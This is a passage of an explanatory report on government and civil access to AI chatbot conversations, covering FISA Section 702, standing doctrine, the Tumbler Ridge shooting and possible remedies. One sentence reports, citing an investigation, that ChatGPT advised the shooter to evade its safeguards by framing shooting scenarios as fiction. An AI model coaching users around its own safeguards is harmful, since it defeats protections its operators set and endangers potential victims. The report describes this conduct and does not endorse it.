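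According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, the FBI reported 119,383 searches for Americans in 2022, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Opponents of a warrant requirement can cite the 94% drop since 2022 as proof that internal rules work, including those that Congress wrote into law in 2024. But internal rules are easier to relax than a warrant requirement, which would also be easier to manage with fewer searches, since 7,413 a year is about 20 a day. The director's office described the rise in 2025 as slight, though it was 34%.

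A warrant rule would protect the importer, whose emails and name could both be in the databases. It would make little difference to the truck driver, because the conversation about multiple sclerosis should not be in them. It would not help the Turkish official, because the proposals cover only searches about Americans. One bill before Congress would extend Section 702 unchanged, while another would require a warrant and narrow the definition of a provider. If the second bill removed only the 2024 addition to that definition, most AI companies would probably remain covered as remote computing services.

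### Why fear of surveillance rarely gets a case into court

The driver might still avoid asking ChatGPT about politics for fear that the NSA is reading. That chilling effect would almost certainly not be enough for a lawsuit, because federal courts only hear claims from people with standing, meaning a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court could remedy.

In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), political activists sued the US Army for gathering information about lawful protests and storing it in a computer. They argued that the programme's existence discouraged people from speaking. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a subjective chill was "not an adequate substitute for a claim of specific present objective harm". The Army had not ordered or forbidden the activists to do anything, or threatened to punish them. Their own lawyer had also conceded that they were not easily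 chilled.

That concession suggests the rule is awkward, because people whom surveillance has frightened into silence are unlikely to sue the government publicly, and anyone willing to sue may struggle to show that surveillance has silenced them.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702. Some had begun flying abroad to meet clients and sources in person instead of calling them. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that they lacked standing because they had not shown that an injury was "certainly impending". They could not show that the government would target their contacts, use Section 702 to do it, get approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, succeed in collecting the communications and capture theirs among them. The Court also refused to count the travel costs, because people cannot create standing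 by spending money to avoid a harm that might never happen.

This reasoning makes it very hard to establish standing with evidence about behaviour. The flights were an objective change in behaviour, unlike a feeling of unease, but they did not prove that the government had collected anything. For the same reason, even a perfect experiment showing that AI users withhold information would not by itself give those users standing. Such an experiment would be much more useful to a legislator deciding whether to require a warrant.

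In *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA*, the foundation that runs Wikipedia came closer to proving that its communications were collected. It argued that it exchanges so much traffic with people all over the world that the agency must be copying some of it at the internet's main cables. In 2021 a federal appeals court accepted that there was enough evidence of this for a trial, but dismissed the case because defending it would have required the government to reveal state secrets. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2023, so no trial judge weighed Penney's Wikipedia study against the government's criticisms of it.

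An AI user would face all of these obstacles. The Turkish official's chats are the most exposed, but a foreigner abroad has little or no constitutional protection. The importer has constitutional rights but no obvious way to find out whether an agency has the emails. The driver can probably claim only a fear of surveillance.

Criminal defendants are in a better position, because the government must notify them if it plans to use evidence from Section 702 surveillance against them. This notice allowed Hasbajrami to challenge the searches. The requirement does not help the much larger number of people who are never prosecuted.

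A provider that receives a directive knows that the government wants its data and can challenge the directive before the surveillance court, as Yahoo did in 2008. Yahoo argued that the directives violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights, and lost on appeal. Its name stayed secret until 2013, so its customers could not have known that it had brought the challenge.

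## What would protect users' trust, and what it would cost

Yahoo's customers in 2008 would probably have wanted the company to resist the government on their behalf. After a mass shooting in the Canadian town of Tumbler Ridge in February 2026, OpenAI was criticized for noticing a dangerous user and not telling the police. Both reactions make sense, but the safeguards they call for conflict. Warrants and other checks on the government limit when officials can read a chat, while checks on dangerous use require the provider to look at chats itself and sometimes call the police. A provider that watches its users more closely also creates more flags, notes and saved conversations that the government can demand.

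### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, and staff had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report it to the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Some of the safety team had urged the company to alert the authorities, according to Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026).

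On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI discovered that she had opened a second account only after her name became public, and it then shared the account with the police.

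Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team and threatened to legislate if the company did not quickly improve its procedures, as Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures or be forced to* (2026) reports. O'Leary replied that OpenAI had already made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible, because a user can be dangerous without discussing the "target, means, and timing" of an attack. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the June account. OpenAI also promised direct contacts for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

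After a shooting, a company can easily say it would now report the shooter, and nobody outside OpenAI can check how many harmless accounts would meet the same criteria. According to the letter, the work on the criteria took place "several months ago", so OpenAI may have loosened them before the shooting without rechecking accounts it had already banned. In March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

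OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry". British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reports. The families of seven victims sued in April, and 30 more people who had been at the school sued in September, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). British Columbia sued on 21 September. It alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*.

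OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the suits in September, and filed again on 7 December. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, quotes the company as denying that it has a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn". OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers support its claim that the safeguards often worked. They also suggest that the company held a long record of warning signs, though ChatGPT can refuse harmless requests too.

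The company asked the court to keep the chat logs sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused on 3 December 2026 and set their release for 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found no specific and compelling reason for secrecy, and thought a "blanket" request was especially inappropriate because the press had already reported many of the conversations. Passages with practical guidance on making explosives or other weapons stay sealed for now, and she gave the parties 14 days to meet about how to handle them. She also declined the plaintiffs' request to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, because the case is partly about how ChatGPT responded to someone who described herself as a minor with mental health problems.

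OpenAI had cited the police investigation, British Columbia's privacy law and the Stored Communications Act. Corley answered that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that nobody in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. That finding concerns what OpenAI proved in one sealing dispute, so another court could still decide that the Act applies. But prosecutors and litigants can now cite a federal ruling when they argue that ChatGPT falls outside the statute that does most to protect chats.

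The truck driver would be better placed than Van Rootselaar to keep a conversation sealed. The driver is alive and could object in person, and the conversation about multiple sclerosis has not appeared in the press. The driver would also have no obvious conflict of interest, whereas OpenAI was asking the court to hide evidence of how its own product had behaved.

### What a provider should look for and report

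Nobody knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented killings eight months later. The police would have had to decide whether some conversations about gun violence justified a visit or a search. Still, many people would want the police to have had that chance.

Very few users plan attacks. Suppose 800 million people use an assistant and 100 of them are planning one. An automated system flags 90 of the 100, along with 0.1% of everyone else, or about 800,000 people. Under strict criteria, human reviewers report 60 of the 90 flagged attackers and 1% of the flagged innocent people, or about 8,000. Under looser criteria, they report 75 attackers and 5% of the flagged innocent people, or about 40,000. The looser criteria identify 15 more attackers, but the police also receive the names and chats of about 32,000 more innocent people, over 2,000 for each extra attacker. Real reviewers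 may do much better, but some trade-off remains as long as attackers are rare.

Fiction makes the reviewers' task harder. A Mother Jones investigation cited by the Canadian Press found that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shooting scenarios as fictional or hypothetical. To catch users who follow that advice, reviewers would have to take fiction seriously, and so read many novelists' drafts.

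Reporting can also make people less candid. Someone with violent thoughts they would never act on might stop mentioning them to an assistant that could call the police. They would lose a chance to hear about professional help, and the provider would lose a warning sign. But Van Rootselaar knew from her ban that OpenAI had acted on her chats, and she still opened a second account and carried on. One case can't establish a pattern, but it raises the possibility that monitoring silences harmless users more than dangerous ones.

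Users' trust probably depends a great deal on whom the company tells. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI directs suicidal users to professional help and does not report them to the police. For teenagers with linked accounts, it may notify parents of signs of acute distress, but it shares only what the parents need to keep the child safe. In April 2026 OpenAI also announced a "trusted contact" feature, which lets adults choose someone for the company to notify when they may need support. This should discourage candour less than a call to the police would, because users choose the recipient. It would do little about someone who intends to hurt others and names no contact.

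Legislators, as well as grieving families, are pressing for more reporting. Two weeks after the shooting, Owen and Hayes urged Canadian ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (2026) to bring chatbots under a planned online harms law. In June the government introduced Bill C-34, which would impose a duty to act responsibly on chatbot companies and require protocols for crises involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The bill's effect on users' candour will depend on whether those protocols mainly send users to a helpline or send their chats to the police.

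The American lawsuits could have a similar effect without any new law. If OpenAI loses, providers will have good reason to report too much, because failing to report an attacker can cost them a great deal, while an unnecessary report costs them almost nothing. As OpenAI describes it, the psychotherapist's duty covers a serious threat against "a readily identifiable person". A duty modelled on it would be narrower than OpenAI's own new criteria, which don't require the user to have mentioned a target.

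American law may also limit how much providers can report. If the Stored Communications Act covers ChatGPT, OpenAI can voluntarily give police the text of a chat mainly in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. The less imminent the danger, the harder it is for OpenAI to use that exception. And if Congress ordered providers to search every chat for signs of violence, courts might treat them as acting for the government and apply the Fourth Amendment to the searches.

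The public may want less reporting than the reaction to Tumbler Ridge suggests. In the 2025 survey by Tran and colleagues, American ChatGPT users were not detectably more accepting of sharing chats to fight terrorism than of sharing them to improve the service. But the survey asked about terrorism in general, and people might answer differently about a particular user who seemed likely to attack a school.

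### Which routes each remedy closes

Proposals to protect users differ in which routes of access they affect.

| Remedy | Search of the user's device | Police demand to the provider | Section 702 directive | Civil lawsuit | Provider's own report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant rule in statute | No change | Requires probable cause for content | No change | No change | No change |
| User notice, limits on gag orders | No change | User finds out and may object | No change | User finds out and may object | No change unless the law covers it |
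| Fuller request counts | No change | Public sees how often it happens | Public sees only what secrecy rules allow | Public could see how often it happens | Public could see how often it happens |
| Short retention | No change | Removes older chats | Removes older chats not yet collected | Removes older chats unless a court orders otherwise | Little change, since scanning comes first |
| Privilege with exceptions | Limits use as evidence | Limits use as evidence | No change | Blocks use of covered chats | No change in cases of danger |
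| Sealed design | No change | Blocks most content | Blocks most content | Blocks demands to the provider but not to the user | Blocks most reports |

None of these measures stops an officer from searching a phone with its owner's consent. Only a sealed design does much to limit providers' voluntary reports.

### Warrants, notice and published counts

A statutory warrant rule would turn the providers' current practice into law. Congress could amend the Stored Communications Act to state that prompts and replies are content, that AI companies are covered providers, and that police need a warrant for content of any age. The first two statements would matter more now that Corley has ruled. Account details would still be available by subpoena. Searches of foreign intelligence databases for information about Americans would need a separate rule.

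The rule would hinder investigators only slightly, because OpenAI already asks for a warrant before it hands over content. The rule would not have hindered the investigation in Tumbler Ridge if it kept the present exception for emergencies. OpenAI could still have warned the police before the killings, and the police could easily have shown probable cause afterward. Investigators would be hindered more if Congress extended the rule to account details, which police often use to establish probable cause.

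OpenAI already promises to tell users about government demands for their chats, but a gag order can prevent this. Congress could require a judge to find a specific reason for each gag order, such as a suspect who is likely to flee, and to set an end date. Once the order expired, the provider would tell the user about the demand. End dates would also reassure people whose chats nobody has requested. Users who have heard nothing cannot now tell whether the police never asked or a judge barred the provider from telling them. If every gag order eventually ended, years without a notice would be good evidence that no demand had succeeded.

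Early notice can damage an investigation, because suspects may destroy other evidence or warn their accomplices. The chats themselves are safer, since the provider can preserve a copy before it tells anyone. Notice after the investigation does much less damage, but it comes too late for the user to stop the disclosure. Neither kind would necessarily reach people the provider itself reports. OpenAI's published account of its safety reviews includes no promise to tell users that it has contacted the police about them.

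Fuller counts would let the public judge how common access to chats is, though they would not keep any chat private. They could include gag orders and reverse searches, which the existing totals leave out. OpenAI also gives no figure for its reports to police about planned violence, although O'Leary promised the Canadian government "transparency regarding our reporting to law enforcement" in February 2026.

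The most useful figure would be how many of those reports were mistaken. If the police found nothing in 99 cases out of 100, the public might want stricter criteria for reporting, while a much lower error rate would support looser ones. To publish this figure, OpenAI would need the police to say what came of each report. The other drawbacks are minor. A very small count could alert a suspect, but a provider can publish a range or delay publication.

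### Keeping less

Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, told Bloomberg Government that if AI companies "really cared about privacy, they wouldn't be collecting all this data". He was criticising OpenAI's attempt in court to protect chats it had chosen to keep.

Keeping conversations for less time reduces what anyone can obtain later. Someone who has used ChatGPT every day for three years and never deletes anything has nearly 1,100 days of stored conversations. A 30-day limit would leave less than 3% of those days. The user would not have to remember to delete anything or predict which conversations might matter in court.

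A limit on how long a provider keeps chats fails when a court orders the provider to preserve data, as happened to OpenAI in 2025. It also doesn't protect recent chats, which are often the ones police want.

The main drawback of a strict 30-day limit is lost evidence. Eight months passed between the ban and the killings in Tumbler Ridge, so the limit would have erased the first account's conversations long before February. Neither the police nor the families could then have learned from OpenAI's records what its staff had seen. Solomon's request to look again at a year of flagged messages would also have been impossible to fulfill. Providers could preserve much of this evidence by keeping flagged chats for longer and deleting the rest. But the flagged chats include some of the most sensitive ones, and many of the people who wrote them will have done nothing wrong.

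### A privilege with exceptions for danger

A law creating the AI privilege that Altman proposes would have to specify which conversations qualify, perhaps those seeking medical, psychological or legal help, and who can waive the protection. If the parties disagreed, a judge could read the chat privately and decide whether it is protected. An exception for serious threats would let the provider warn the police.

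Such an exception helps prevent future harm, but it does not help people who have already been harmed. The motorist whom the truck driver injured wants to prove that the driver knew about the numb hands and blurred vision. The exception would not apply after the crash, so a privilege for medical questions would keep that chat out of the trial and make it harder for the motorist to win compensation. Legislators could add an exception for users who put others at risk, but that might leave the people most anxious about a diagnosis with the least protection.

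A privilege could also protect the provider from scrutiny. Attorney-client privilege survives the client's death, and a similar rule for AI might have let Van Rootselaar's estate keep the logs out of the lawsuits against OpenAI. The law would therefore need another exception for claims about the assistant's own conduct.

OpenAI's position in the Tumbler Ridge cases makes the comparison with therapy harder to defend. The company argues that it doesn't have a therapist's duty to warn, while its chief executive wants users to have something like a therapy patient's confidentiality. A legislature could grant that confidentiality without imposing the duty, so the two positions don't strictly contradict each other. But Robbins, who opposes an AI privilege, points out that existing privileges come with enforceable duties.

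### Chats the provider cannot open

Engineers can build a sealed assistant, such as the WhatsApp mode that Meta launched in May 2026, in two main ways.

The simpler way is to run the model on the user's own phone. The prompt never leaves the device, so the provider has nothing to hand over. But a phone has far less computing power than a data centre, so the model has to be smaller and usually gives worse answers.

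The other way is confidential computing, which runs a larger model on a server whose owner cannot read the data being processed. The server's processor has a sealed area whose memory it encrypts with keys that never leave the chip. Before sending anything, the user's phone requests a signed statement of which software is running there and compares it with an approved version, a check called remote attestation. If the two match, the phone encrypts the prompt so that only the sealed area can decrypt it. The model generates its reply inside that area, and the software encrypts the reply for the phone and keeps no readable copy. If the truck driver asked about multiple sclerosis this way, a warrant served on the provider would produce at most the account details and the time of the chat.

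Users still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever approves the software. A flaw in the chip could let in an attacker, especially one with physical access to the server. The provider could also release a new version of the software that copies prompts, though publishing every version for outside researchers to inspect makes that harder to do secretly.

This remedy would reduce safety more than any other. The model could still refuse a request or show a helpline number, because software can do both without alerting the provider. But with this design, OpenAI's staff could not have reviewed Van Rootselaar's conversations in June 2025. After the shooting, the police and the families could have recovered the logs only from her devices, if a copy survived there. The public might never have learned how ChatGPT had answered her. The design can therefore also make it harder for users' lawyers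 to build a case against the provider.

Christakis intends a sealed mode for health and other sensitive subjects, but the provider could not check that users kept it for those, and someone planning an attack might choose it because nobody can read it. Engineers could add an automatic check that runs inside the sealed area and ends the conversation when it detects planning for violence. The check could also release the conversation to human reviewers, which would restore some of the safety benefit, but users could then no longer rely on the provider being unable to read their chats. A government could also demand that the check look for something else, such as plans for a protest.

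### Whether reassurance brings candour back

People who hold back do so because of what they believe about who can access their conversations, so a remedy can get them to speak freely again only if they know about it and trust it. No study appears to have tested whether a warrant rule or a sealed design makes people tell an AI assistant more. Related experiments suggest that reassurance can work, within limits.

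People in the experiment by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues were more open when they thought nobody was observing them. Cox and colleagues tested a promise to forget, which had a clear effect only for the more sensitive subject. But neither experiment involved a government, and people who feel more comfortable don't necessarily disclose more.

About a third of the participants in the study of privacy controls doubted that such controls would work, and this disbelief is a serious obstacle to protecting trust. Most people cannot inspect a processor or a secret court's orders, so they have to rely on the company, on researchers who have checked its design, or on news reports. A widely reported release of one person's chats, even those of someone who had killed eight people, could easily affect users' trust more than a statistic showing that such releases are rare.

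A guarantee can also remind users of the threat it protects them from, much as the cookie notice did in Stoycheff and colleagues' 2023 experiment. A banner saying that the government needs a warrant to read a chat might frighten people who had never thought about the government reading their chats. Providers could reduce this risk by making protection the default and explaining it in the settings, but then fewer users would know about it.

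Reassurance that gets users to speak openly could still harm them if it promises too much. If the truck driver saw the word "sealed" and described every symptom, the provider could not read the conversation, but the injured motorist's lawyer could still demand the copy on the driver's phone. A useful notice would therefore tell users that the company cannot read their chats but that a court can still order users to produce them, even though the warning about courts may make some users hold back.
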